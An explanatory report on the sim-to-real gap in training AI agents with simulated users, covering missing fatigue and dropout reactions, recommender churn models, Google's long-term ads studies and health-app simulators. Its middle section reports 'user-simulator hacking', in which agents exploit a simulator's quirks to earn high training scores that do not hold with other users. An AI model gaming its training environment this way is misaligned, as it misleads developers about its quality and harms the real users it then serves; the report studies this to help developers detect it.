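# Sim-to-real gaps in training and evaluating AI agents

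## Simulated users, and what an agent learns when they cannot tire or leave

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of an interaction, so that developers can train or test an AI agent without people. An agent here is a system that completes tasks in several steps, such as answering a customer, looking up an order, and issuing a refund. Today the simulator is usually a language model. Some developers instruct a general model to act as a user (a role-playing simulator), while others train a model on records of real people (a fitted simulator). The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the agent behaves or scores in simulation and how it does in real use.

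Part of the gap comes from human reactions that simulated users lack. One is fatigue (health researchers call it habituation), in which people respond less and less to a repeated message. Another is dropout (also known as churn, attrition or disengagement), in which people leave and lose any benefit the service might have given them later. A simulator that cannot produce such a reaction at all has missing feedback. An agent trained in it can learn to drive people away without being penalized.

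Developers accept simulated users because practice on people is slow, expensive and sometimes risky for those people. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and gradually shifts towards those that earned more. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang (2025) points out that getting such a method to work on a new problem can take many attempts even in a fast simulator. On a live service every attempt affects somebody, and in clinical trials a single round of data collection easily takes months. Simulated data costs less and arrives faster, as Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*. Training can also require more conversations than volunteers could provide. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a way to generate practice tasks for agents in retail, travel, banking and similar services,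 reports a training run of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task. On the usual reading of those settings, that comes to about half a million conversations of up to 50 turns each, all with a language model as the user.

Tests need repetition too. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline to test how reliably an agent can solve the same task repeatedly. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts was about 25%. Measuring this requires a customer who will make the same complaint eight times in the same spirit, which a person would soon tire of doing.

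The problem first arose in robotics. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, quoted an earlier warning from Rodney Brooks that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones. Researchers came to call the difference in performance the "reality gap", a term that *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) explains. It is now also commonly called the "sim-to-real gap".

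### The user as the transition

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a*. A transition rule, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state, and a reward rule, *R*(*s*, *a*), scores the step. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Usually the agent has only an observation of the state, such as the words a person typed but not the person's mood. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

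Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply this frame to agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models of which language models are the best-known kind. They write the gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψₛ is its score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in reality. They then trace the gap to four places where the simulated process can differ from the real one:

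- **Observation.** Real requests contain typos, irrelevant text and languages that were rare in training. In results that the paper reproduces, GPT-5's error rate in using software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the request came in Chinese instead of English. A typical failure is that the model understands the request and then copies Chinese words into a field where the software expects English.
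- **Action.** The tools on offer in training are neatly distinct. In real use they overlap, and their names can mislead.
- **Transition.** A simulated tool answers at once and correctly, while a real one times out or returns half an answer.
- **Reward.** Training rewards count correct results and ignore delay and cost.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiment that tests its framework as a whole. Separating the four mismatches is still useful because they need different fixes.

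So far, users have appeared in this report as part of what the agent observes, as the source of messy requests. When an agent deals with people, users also act as the transition function of the decision process, because their reactions determine what the agent encounters next, whether a warm reply, a curt one, silence, or no user at all. Developers can imitate typos by adding them to test questions, since typos don't depend on what the agent has done. They can't reproduce a user's annoyance at a fifth reminder by altering the input, because that annoyance comes from having received the previous four.

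Yao and colleagues gave their simulated customer a state made up of an instruction (who the customer is, what they want, how they talk) and the conversation so far. A language model samples a reply to each message from the agent, and both are added to the state. When the customer emits a stop signal, the conversation ends and a program compares the shop's database with the one the correct actions would have produced. The customer can therefore leave early, and the agent fails if a required refund has not gone through by then. But the state covers only one conversation, so a customer who got the refund, found the whole business tiresome and never came back counts as a success. In *LOGIGEN*, the simulated user's stop signal means the goal was achieved. A conversation can also end when it departs irrecoverably from the task or reaches the turn limit, but there is no separate ending for a user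 who gives up.

Such an omission matters more when the world reacts strongly to the agent. The newsletter Understanding AI gave two robot tasks as examples in 2026. The company Figure trained a robot to walk using only simulation, and says the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Trial and error in simulation worked far less well when researchers tried it for hammering a nail. The chief executive of another robotics company explained that when a robot walks, "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer shifts in the hand with every blow, and a slightly wrong model of the forces can teach a technique that works only in simulation. People react far more than hammers do, and nobody can write down their reactions as equations.

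### Noise, inaccurate reactions and absent ones

Randomness, wrong parameters and unmodelled effects are three different sources of error in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists them separately among the many causes of the gap for robots, and the same distinction works for simulated people.

Noise is variation that the simulator lacks or has in the wrong amount, as when a real customer words the same request differently on Monday and on Friday. Jakobi and colleagues evolved control programs in simulation for a small two-wheeled robot, which had to avoid obstacles in one task and find a lamp in the other. They ran each task five times with no noise, five times with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. The match between the robot's real and simulated behaviour depended on the noise level, and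 was very good when the noise was realistic. The researchers judged the match by eye, and their robot was unusually easy to model. Still, the remedy is to measure the real noise and add the same amount to the simulator.

A simulated user's reaction is inaccurate if it occurs too often, too weakly or at the wrong moment. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with recorded sessions of real ones. The comparison showed that two of its simulators more often asked for extra work, such as another run of the checks, that the real user had never requested.

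A simulated user can also fail to react to what the agent does. Another simulator in the same comparison works from scripted messages. When the agent departed from the recorded session, the script had no suitable reply, so the simulated user mostly accepted what the agent had done or told it to carry on. This is close to not reacting at all, since the agent gets the same assent for very different behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they capture some user behaviours, miss others and invent some.

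Developers can fix an inaccurate reaction by correcting a setting, but an absent reaction has no setting to correct. If a robot simulator has the wrong friction, somebody can measure the floor and change the friction coefficient, but a simulator that leaves out wear and tear has no coefficient for it. Domain randomisation is a standard remedy in which developers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across the whole range. It also requires the parameter to exist, so developers can randomise a dropout rate between 1% and 10% only if the simulator has one.

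Theorists of online platforms have studied user dropout for years. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) studies a platform that must learn what a user will tolerate, such as an app that could send so many notifications that the user turns them off. In its basic model, each user has a hidden threshold. The platform earns a reward that depends on its action as long as the action stays below the threshold, and the user leaves the first time an action exceeds it. *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue* (2019) treats a sequence of marketing messages whose recipient may unsubscribe or delete the app at any point. (In a bandit problem, a program learns by repeatedly choosing among options.) *Fatigue-aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (2020) adds boredom with similar recommendations. In all three, the designers wrote leaving into the model's transition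 rules by hand.

A language model trained on conversations does not learn so easily when users leave. As the marketing paper observes, a platform can always see the response to the first message, but once a user has abandoned it there is no response to the later ones. *MIMESIS* (2026), a recent fitted simulator meant as a training environment for agents, starts from records of human conversations and learns to predict the user's next utterance from the dialogue so far. Users who have left produce no utterance, so the model has no example of leaving to learn from unless the builders record the departure as an event. Even then, a log that stops looks much the same whether the person was satisfied or fed up. *MIMESIS* also addresses a related problem, that logs show what users say and generally omit why, by adding a dataset in which people report their reasons for sending a message and their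 reactions to the assistant's replies. This ought to help with reactions short of leaving, but it helps less with departures, because people who have left are not there to report their reasons.

### Why optimisation makes an absent reaction dangerous

When a simulated user lacks a reaction that real people have, training makes the omission more harmful. Training moves the agent towards whatever scores well, and an action scores better than it should if the simulator cannot show the harm it does. An agent that chose its actions at random would annoy people only sometimes, and its score in simulation would be only somewhat too high. Aljalbout and colleagues describe robot policies that perform superbly in simulation by exploiting its errors and odd corner cases, and they include wrong assumptions about simulated people among the things a policy can exploit. An agent can do this without intending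 to cheat, because training compares many actions and keeps the ones with the highest recorded reward.

*LOGIGEN* trained two copies of an agent with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. For the first copy, the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, was 0.1, making the simulated user nearly predictable. For the second, it was 1.0. The first agent earned higher rewards in training and earned them sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on a benchmark with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the user. On the retail tasks, the first agent's score rose until about step 600 to 700 of training and then fell sharply, although its score with the simulator used in training stayed high. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first's. The paper calls this effect user-simulator hacking.

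The experiment shows that more training can make an agent worse with users other than the simulator it trained on, and that the training score does not reflect this decline. However, it did not test the agent with people, since GPT-4.1 is also a simulator. If two language models omit the same human behavior, training an agent on one and testing it on the other will not reveal the omission. Raising the temperature as a remedy does not fix this either. It varies the replies the model already gives, which helps with noise and may lessen an inaccuracy, but a simulated user who never tires at temperature 0.1 will not start to tire at 1.0. The researchers regard temperature as a first step and propose other changes, including simulated users who interrupt at random.

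Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly and does not need to, since a policy can be robust to the differences that remain. Leaving out a human reaction is harmless when the agent's actions do not affect that reaction, or when the actions that earn the most in simulation also keep people content. A tutor that gives better explanations, for example, probably earns more in simulation and keeps its students content. Trouble begins when the actions that earn the most are not the ones that keep people content, and when the agent can keep pushing one quantity (messages, questions, discounts, minutes of attention) in the direction that the simulator rewards.

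### An example: how many messages a day?

Suppose an agent in a wellbeing app can send a user one, two, three or four messages a day. Each extra message helps, but less than the one before, so the daily benefit *b* while the user stays is 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 or 1.00, respectively. The chance *h* that the user leaves for good at the end of each day also rises with the number of messages, from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. These figures are invented for illustration.

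The user is certainly there on day 1. They are there on day 2 with probability 1 − *h*, on day 3 with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Adding up the daily benefits over *T* days gives a geometric series:

b × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^(T−1)] = b(1 − (1 − h)^T) / h.

In a simulator without dropout *h* is zero, every term in the brackets equals 1, and the total is just *bT*.

| Messages a day | Daily benefit while the user stays | Chance of leaving at the end of each day | Total over 100 days, simulator without dropout | Expected total over 100 days, with dropout | Expected total over 7 days, with dropout |
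|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 50 | 31.7 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2% | 80 | **34.7** | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 4% | 95 | 23.3 | **5.9** |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8% | **100** | 12.5 | 5.5 |

An agent trained in the simulator without dropout settles on sending four messages a day, which earns 100 there. With people, the same policy earns 12.5, the least of the four policies, and sending two a day earns the most, 34.7. This is because people leave sooner at four messages a day, when the average user stays for 12.5 of the 100 days, than at two, when the average is about 43.

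In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the gap G is 18.3 for one message, 45.3 for two, 71.7 for three and 87.5 for four. The simulator overstates the value of every policy, including the best one. The overstatement grows with the number of messages because more messages drive more people to leave, so the policy with the highest simulated score is also the one whose score is furthest from the truth. If the overstatement had been the same for all four policies, the totals would have been wrong but the simulator would still have led to the right choice. More training will not help, because four messages are worth 1.00 a day in this simulator even if the agent tries them a million times.

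The other two faults would have done less damage in this case. Random variation in the daily benefit would average out over enough trials. A simulator that included dropout but set every rate to half its true value would get the totals wrong but still favour two messages.

The obvious safeguard is a trial with real users, and the last column shows what a one-week trial would find. Three messages a day comes first with 5.9, four comes second with 5.5, and two, the best policy over 100 days, comes third. Real users do leave, but most are still there after seven days (56% even at four messages a day), so the loss has had little time to build up. In this example, the trial would have to last 20 days before two messages overtook three, and it would need a great many users to detect the difference, which is tiny at that point. From day 139 onwards, one message a day has the highest expected total.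 The best policy therefore depends on how long a period is counted, and a developer who tests for a week has chosen a week, perhaps without noticing.

The example is more favourable than reality in one respect, because each message does as much good on day 90 as on day 1. It includes dropout but not fatigue, whereas some simulators of health-app users let the response wear off as messages accumulate. The example is also simple enough to solve on paper. With a real agent, nobody knows the leaving rates in advance, and learning them means losing users. *Learning with Abandonment* considers the strictest case, in which crossing a person's threshold once loses them for ever, and finds no value in actively trying to learn where that threshold lies. Simulators therefore lack this information largely because it is the hardest kind to get from people.

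Finding out whether real agents go wrong in this way means answering two questions. The first is whether agents trained on simulated people fail with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the general risk that an agent overfits to the quirks of its training environment and fails outside it, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) remarks that training against simulated users tacitly assumes that the simulator's strength makes no difference. The second question is whether the tests developers run before release have the same omission, so that an agent with a harmful habit passes them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that today's simulated users create an "easy mode" for the agents they are supposed to test. If the answer to both questions is yes, the omission that causes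 the fault in training also hides it in testing, and users are the first to discover it.

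## Recommendation and advertising: simulated viewers and real ones

Recommender systems choose the next video, product or article a person sees. They offer evidence on both questions because researchers have built simulators for them with explicit rules for when a simulated user leaves, and the companies that run them have enough users to measure reactions that take months to develop.

### How a simulated viewer clicks, leaves and returns

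To train a recommender in simulation, developers have it show a simulated user a short list of items (a slate). A response model gives the probability of each possible reaction, such as a click or a like, and the simulator samples reactions from those probabilities. A leave rule then determines whether the session continues, and in some simulators a return rule sets the time of the next visit. The recommender's reward may count clicks, the length of the session, or how soon the user comes back. Developers can fit the response model to a platform's logs, which record what people clicked. They have less evidence for the leave rule, because the logs don't show why a person left.

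KuaiSim (Zhao et al., 2023), a simulator of people watching short videos, has all three parts. Zhao and colleagues built it on KuaiRand, a collection of logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and also ran it on a set of film ratings. Ordinary logs show only how people reacted to videos the app chose for them. For KuaiRand, Kuaishou also inserted random videos into people's feeds, so the logs include reactions to videos the app might never have recommended. But the version that *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) used covers only 0.7% of the possible pairs of user and video, with about 1.4 million interactions between 27,077 users and 7,551 videos. The response model has to extrapolate for the other pairs.

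Si and Wei trained recommenders in KuaiSim after changing the rule for when users leave, so that session length depended on the user's responses. In their version, each simulated user has a stock of patience. A slate that draws at least one positive response uses up 1 unit, a slate that draws none uses up 2, and the session ends when less than 1 unit remains. In a more lenient setting, a slate that draws a positive response uses up only 0.4 units.

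Simulated users can therefore drop out, but only within narrow limits. On the film ratings, several recommenders in the lenient setting reached the maximum session length of 48 requests. A starting patience of 20 would produce that ceiling, because subtracting 0.4 at each of 48 steps leaves 0.8. With the same starting patience, a user who liked nothing would still sit through ten slates. So this user can't leave over a single slate, however offensive, or stay past the 48th, however good the slates are. Session length also can't distinguish between recommenders that have all reached the ceiling.

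The rule also penalizes weak slates too little. If a slate has six items and each has a 30% chance of a click (figures chosen for illustration), the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A user who clicks one item loses no extra patience for disliking the other five. A recommender can therefore fill a slate with poor items as long as one gets a click, but a real viewer might resent the other five.

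Si and Wei found that clicks in the simulator varied little across users, while likes depended more on users' preferences. If clicking keeps simulated users from losing patience and leaving, and they all click on much the same videos, then they also stay for much the same videos, and a recommender gains little by learning individual tastes. It could earn a high score by showing generally popular videos that would bore many of the real people whose behavior was logged. Likes are the safer signal in this simulator, but basing the reward on them does not fix the click model.

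KuaiSim also gave Si and Wei's method a kind of feedback that real users rarely provide. Their recommender first narrows down the candidate items, and the method needs feedback on whether the remaining items include one nearly as good as the best available. The simulator can provide this because its response model covers every item. Real users react only to the items they are shown, and Si and Wei acknowledge that these reactions generally can't show whether such an item was kept. A developer would need a substitute for this feedback to use the method on a live service.

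The project's documentation, *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, defines two measures of behaviour across sessions. Return time is the average gap between one session and the next, and retention is the average rate at which users visit again. Of the three algorithms it lists, the best reached a retention of 0.607 and the worst 0.572. A user who never comes back has no return time, so the average return time can look good even as users leave, and only retention could show the loss.

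Earlier toolkits left more of this to the developer. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (2024) describes *RecSim*, which Google researchers released in 2019, as a customizable environment in which the developer specifies the users' preferences, hidden states, dynamics and choices. A developer can write a departure rule into those dynamics but can't get one from the data. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the user models in *RecSim* and several similar toolkits overly simplistic. KuaiSim improved on them by using a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict users' responses, so its simulated clicks are based on data. In Si and Wei's experiments, however, the researchers still chose the numbers that determine how patient those users are.

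### How leaving changes the best policy

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, worked out what a recommender should do when a disappointed user may leave for good. In their model a user who clicks on a recommendation always stays for another. A user who does not click leaves with some probability. Write *P* for the chance of a click on a given category of item and Λ for the chance of leaving after not clicking. Each recommendation then ends the session with probability Λ(1 − *P*), so the average session lasts 1/[Λ(1 − *P*)] recommendations. Each of them earns *P* clicks on average, which gives an expected total of

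P / [Λ(1 − P)].

If all users have the same tastes, the best policy is to keep recommending the category for which this number is largest, which may not be the category people click most often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people click on 60% of celebrity videos and that half of those who don't click leave. The formula gives 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4), or 3 clicks per user. If people click on only 50% of cooking videos but just a fifth of those who don't click leave, it gives 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5), or 5 clicks per user. In a simulator without dropout, celebrity videos would score higher, just as four messages a day did in the earlier example.

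When users can leave, the recommender can also learn less about each of them. In a simulator without dropout, it can try something unusual, see that the user dislikes it and switch to something else, so a bad guess wastes only one round. If the user leaves after a bad guess, the recommender can't use what it learned to make that person a better recommendation.

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. The recommender is given how much each type likes each category, but not which type the current user is. The user leaves after the first recommendation they dislike.

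| | Chance of liking category 1 | Chance of liking category 2 | Expected likes if always shown category 1 | Expected likes if always shown category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User type 1 | 95% | 79% | 19.0 | 3.8 |
| User type 2 | 10% | 81% | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Average user | 52.5% | 80% | 9.6 | 4.0 |

A short-sighted recommender always picks category 2, since the average user is much more likely to like it. The best policy always recommends category 1 and earns more than twice as many likes, because type 1 users stay long enough to more than make up for the others. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the ratio between the likes earned by the best policy and by the short-sighted one can be arbitrarily large.

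The best policy in this example, recommending category 1, also drives people away. It loses 47.5% of users at the first recommendation, compared with 20% for category 2, and nearly all the users lost are type 2. The recommender does this even with a perfectly accurate model of who leaves and when, because its reward is the total number of likes and a few devoted users supply most of them. Adding dropout to a simulator corrects each policy's score, but the reward determines whether the agent tries to keep people. A developer who cares about type 2 users would have to change the reward as well.

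The best policy sometimes switches categories partway through a session. In one of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, the recommender should offer one category for seven rounds and another from then on, because a user who keeps clicking is increasingly likely to be the type that prefers the second. Switching gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user over never switching. Although the example proves that a fixed policy can be suboptimal, it would be a poor reason to build a more complicated recommender.

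Both models leave out fatigue. The chance that a given person likes a category is the same at the hundredth recommendation as at the first, and a satisfied user never leaves. Keinan and Ben-Porat also assume that the recommender knows all the probabilities in advance. Ben-Porat and colleagues provide a method for learning them. The total number of clicks lost by not knowing the probabilities at the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the loss per user shrinks as more people use the system.

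### Google's measurement of a slow reaction

These models show what would follow if users reacted in a certain way. The best evidence that real users have slow reactions, and that ordinary tests miss them, comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes work at Google on "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". People become less inclined to click on any ad after seeing many useless ones, and more inclined after seeing good ones.

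Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the existing version (A), another gets the new version (B), and analysts compare the two. Suppose version B shows more ads. Group B will probably click on more ads immediately because it sees more of them. If its members are also slowly learning to ignore ads, the immediate increase hides this decline. Running the test for longer gives the decline time to develop but does not separate it from the immediate effect, which shifts with the season and other changes to the site. The Google researchers found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

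They solved the problem by giving both groups the same version for a while after the test. Since everybody now saw the same kind of page, any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had experienced before. However, this design gives an answer only after the treatment has ended, which can take months.

The researchers also added a way to track the change as it happened. The experiments tracked cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a browser. One set of cookies received version B every day of the study. Each day, the researchers also drew a new random set from a large pool that normally received version A, and gave it version B for that day only. Users in both sets saw version B on the day of the comparison, but those in the first set had weeks of experience with it and those in the second had almost none. The difference between the two sets measured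 how much the long exposure had changed users' behaviour.

The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a nearly exponential curve, and the same rate of learning fitted all ten reasonably well. We can use a curve of this shape to work out how much a short test would miss. If half of the eventual change took 60 days to appear (an assumption for illustration), a two-week test would miss about 85% of it. Google's long-term studies usually ran for about three months.

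Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its ad-ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing a given ad, with more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. On smartphones, where the long-term effects were strong, the company cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They concede that short tests may well support the idea that more ads bring in more money, but call the idea misguided in the long run. A recommender trained on simulated users whose willingness to click never changes would also learn that more ads bring in more money.

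*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the study, attributes this change in users' willingness to click to the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. A simulator that lowered the click rate a little after every ad would move it in the wrong direction for users who had seen good ads, because those users became more willing to click.

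These results call for some caution because a cookie doesn't correspond exactly to one person, and people whose browsers keep cookies for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicts the change so reliably. They also ran other checks, including tests that should show no effect. Their answer is good, though they were studying their own company's product. The measurements are averages over large groups, so they don't show how quickly any individual tires of ads. Someone searching for a plumber may also respond to ads quite differently from someone scrolling through a feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to follow how members' behaviour changes over time under different ad densities, because revenue and engagement often conflict in the feed.

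### Live results, and a simulated user who gets tired

Some policies trained in simulators have outperformed others in tests on real users. A well-known example comes from *Virtual Taobao*, a simulator that Alibaba researchers fitted to the records of shoppers on the company's Taobao site and described in 2019. They reported that policies trained only in the simulator did better on the real site than policies trained by conventional supervised learning. This result matters because it shows that an incomplete simulator can still teach something useful. But it covers only the reactions that appear during the live test, and the Google study gives a reason to expect others later.

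Hohnhold and colleagues at Google used their long studies to build models that predict, from measures available in a short test, how users' behaviour will eventually change. These models are not full user simulators, but they serve the same purpose as a fatigue rule would in one, and Google used them to set the goals it optimised its ads for. They worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. Each data point was a study of about three months, so Google had very little data to fit the models to, and the researchers warn that standard checks can seriously overstate a model's accuracy with so little data. A model can evidently include slow reactions once someone has measured them, but measuring them took years of experiments on real people.

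Developers of newer simulators increasingly use language models. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recommenders that involve language-model agents, found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. The choice of model affects the results. *SimRec* (2026) describes a recommender that learns by searching, asking questions and recommending in simulated conversations. When its developers replaced the simulator's language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, with Kimi-K2.6, the recommender found slightly more of the relevant products in its top 100 (up 0.78 percentage points) but put the right one first less often (down 1.66 points). With GLM-5.1 as the simulated user, it improved on every measure. The developers note that these results do not establish which simulated user gives the more faithful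 feedback. The recommender might score higher with a simulated user that is more realistic or with one that is just easier to satisfy.

*PsyBer-Agent* tries to supply one of the missing reactions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, argue that most simulators based on language models produce plausible single actions without any mechanism that connects them over time. Their simulated user carries three numbers between 0 and 1 from one step to the next, standing for mental reserve, emotional satisfaction, and how well the content fits the user's self-image. After each item the reserve *C* changes according to

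C(next) = C + 0.35 × (A − F),

where *A* is the attraction of the item and *F* is fatigue. Attraction depends partly on novelty. Fatigue depends on how demanding the item is and on how much similar material the user has already had. If fatigue exceeds attraction by 0.2 at every step, the reserve drops by 0.07 each time, and a user who started at 0.7 has none left after ten items. A run of similar videos can therefore wear this user out, which KuaiSim's patience rule, in the form that Si and Wei used, would register only if the user stopped responding to them.

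The simulated user can pick an item from the slate or skip, but it cannot leave the service. Fatigue can make it skip repeatedly, but the recommender always gets another chance to offer something it will pick. In terms of the messaging example above, the simulator models a response that wears off but does not model dropout.

Zhang and colleagues calculate psychological states, including fatigue, by applying their own fixed equations to logged clicks, because the logs don't record how anyone felt. They use these states as a reference for training, so agreement with them shows only that the simulator is consistent with the equations. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the three numbers match independently measured psychological states.

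A study compared 500 consenting users of a website with 500 users simulated by *PsyBer-Agent*. Both groups browsed the same interface and chose from the same replayed slates. The people clicked 30.0% of the time and the simulated users 29.6%, and two measures of ranking quality were about as close. Removing the simulator's memory increased the difference in click rate from 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, and removing the user profile as well increased it to 5.0. Agreement on individual decisions was much weaker. In a separate replay of film data, with ten decisions per user, *PsyBer-Agent* was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 25.4% for the four rival simulators.

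Close averages are weak evidence about fatigue. People who click on 40% of items in the first half of a session and 20% in the second have the same average as people who click on 30% throughout, but only the first group is getting tired. Ten decisions are also very few for a reaction that took weeks or months to develop in Google's experiments. The simulator matched the logs less well when the researchers removed the whole psychological component, but that component includes much more than fatigue. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish that the simulator can predict users' satisfaction or rank competing recommenders as a live A/B test would.

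## Health apps: simulated patients who get used to messages or quit

Some designers of health apps build their simulators around fatigue and dropout, because an app cannot help people who ignore its messages or delete it. The agents in these apps deliver just-in-time adaptive interventions. At set times, often once or twice a day, an agent uses information such as the time of day or how stressed a person seems to decide whether to send a message encouraging them to walk, brush their teeth or use less cannabis. It then learns from what they do next. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a missing response may mean the person has disengaged, so an agent shouldn't treat it as a neutral result.

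Health-app agents, like other agents, do much of their practice in simulation. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) compared learning methods by giving the agent 1,500 simulated studies of up to 50 days in each run, which no health researcher could organise with real people.

### Fifty days in the life of a simulated walker

Karine and Marlin's simulator, StepCountJITAI, represents one participant in a walking study, for whom the agent makes one decision a day. Each day the simulator randomly picks the participant's context from two equally likely situations, such as stressed or not stressed. The participant also has a habituation level *h* and a disengagement risk *d*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is the number of steps the participant takes beyond their usual count.

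The agent can stay silent, send a generic message, or send a message tailored to one of the two situations. It may have only an uncertain reading of the context, which is wrong about 10% of the time at the default noise setting. The update rules below use the default parameters.

| What the agent does | Habituation *h* | Disengagement risk *d* | Extra steps that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | falls by 10% | stays the same | 0 |
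| Sends a generic message | rises by 0.05 | falls by 10% | 50 × (1 − *h*) |
| Sends a message tailored to the right situation | rises by 0.05 | falls by 10% | 200 × (1 − *h*) |
| Sends a message tailored to the wrong situation | rises by 0.05 | rises by 0.4 | 0 |

The simulator uses the new value of *h* to calculate the step count, then adds a constant 0.1 steps a day. Neither *h* nor *d* can exceed 1. If *d* goes above 0.99, the participant leaves and all later rewards are zero.

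Suppose a participant starts with both values at zero and the agent makes a mixture of good and bad choices.

| Day | Message | *h* | *d* | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right situation | 0.05 | 0 | 190 |
| 2 | wrong situation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | generic | 0.15 | 0.36 | 42.5 |
| 4 | none | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | right situation | 0.185 | 0.324 | 163 |
| 6 | wrong situation | 0.235 | 0.724 | 0 |
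| 7 | wrong situation | 0.285 | 1 | 0 |

The message on day 5 is as well chosen as the one on day 1 but leads to 27 fewer steps, because the participant has become used to messages. The second wrong message in a row, on day 7, raises the risk to its maximum, so the participant quits and the remaining 43 days of the study add no steps.

Habituation alone can change which policy is best. If an agent always identifies the situation correctly, nobody quits. But if it sends a message every day, *h* reaches 1 on day 20 and the messages stop working, having added about 1,900 steps in total. If it sends a message every other day, *h* levels off at around 0.5 on message days, and the 25 messages add about 3,340 steps. In a simulator without habituation, the daily schedule would add 10,000 steps and the alternate-day schedule 5,000, so the agent would wrongly learn to send messages every day.

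An agent that maximizes only today's steps makes the same mistake even when the simulator includes habituation, because sending a message always yields more steps that day than sending none. Thompson sampling, a simple, widely used learning method, picks actions by their likely immediate reward. In Karine and Marlin's main experiment, it averaged about 1,500 steps per study, compared with about 3,000 for three methods that plan for later rewards. Including habituation in a simulator helps only if the agent's learning method takes later rewards into account.

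In the simulator, habituation also has no effect on the risk of quitting, and every generic message lowers that risk. A participant who gets a generic message every day stops responding to messages entirely by day 20, yet nothing in the simulator makes them quit. Simulated participants quit over irrelevant messages but never over too many, whereas in the invented messaging example at the start, the number of messages drove people away. This may matter little at one message a day, but a developer who adapted the simulator to an app that sends five would have to make habituation affect the risk of quitting.

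### A threshold that nobody can cross

A dropout rule has an effect only if the simulated disengagement risk can cross the threshold. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) uses an extended version of the simulator to test an agent that responds to what participants write. A Thompson sampling agent proposes a message, and a language model can cancel it after reading the participant's latest note, such as "I twisted my ankle". A hidden state in the simulator records whether the participant can walk. While they can't, they earn no steps, and their habituation and disengagement risk each rise by 10% of their current value.

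The researchers cite dropout as part of their motivation, arguing in the introduction that badly chosen messages may cause people to leave and that the app should take their preferences into account before they do. Their description of the simulator includes the rule that ends the study when the risk exceeds a threshold. But according to an appendix, the risk ranges from 0 to 1 and the researchers set the threshold above 1 for the experiments. On those definitions, no simulated participant could leave. The researchers give no reason for the setting.

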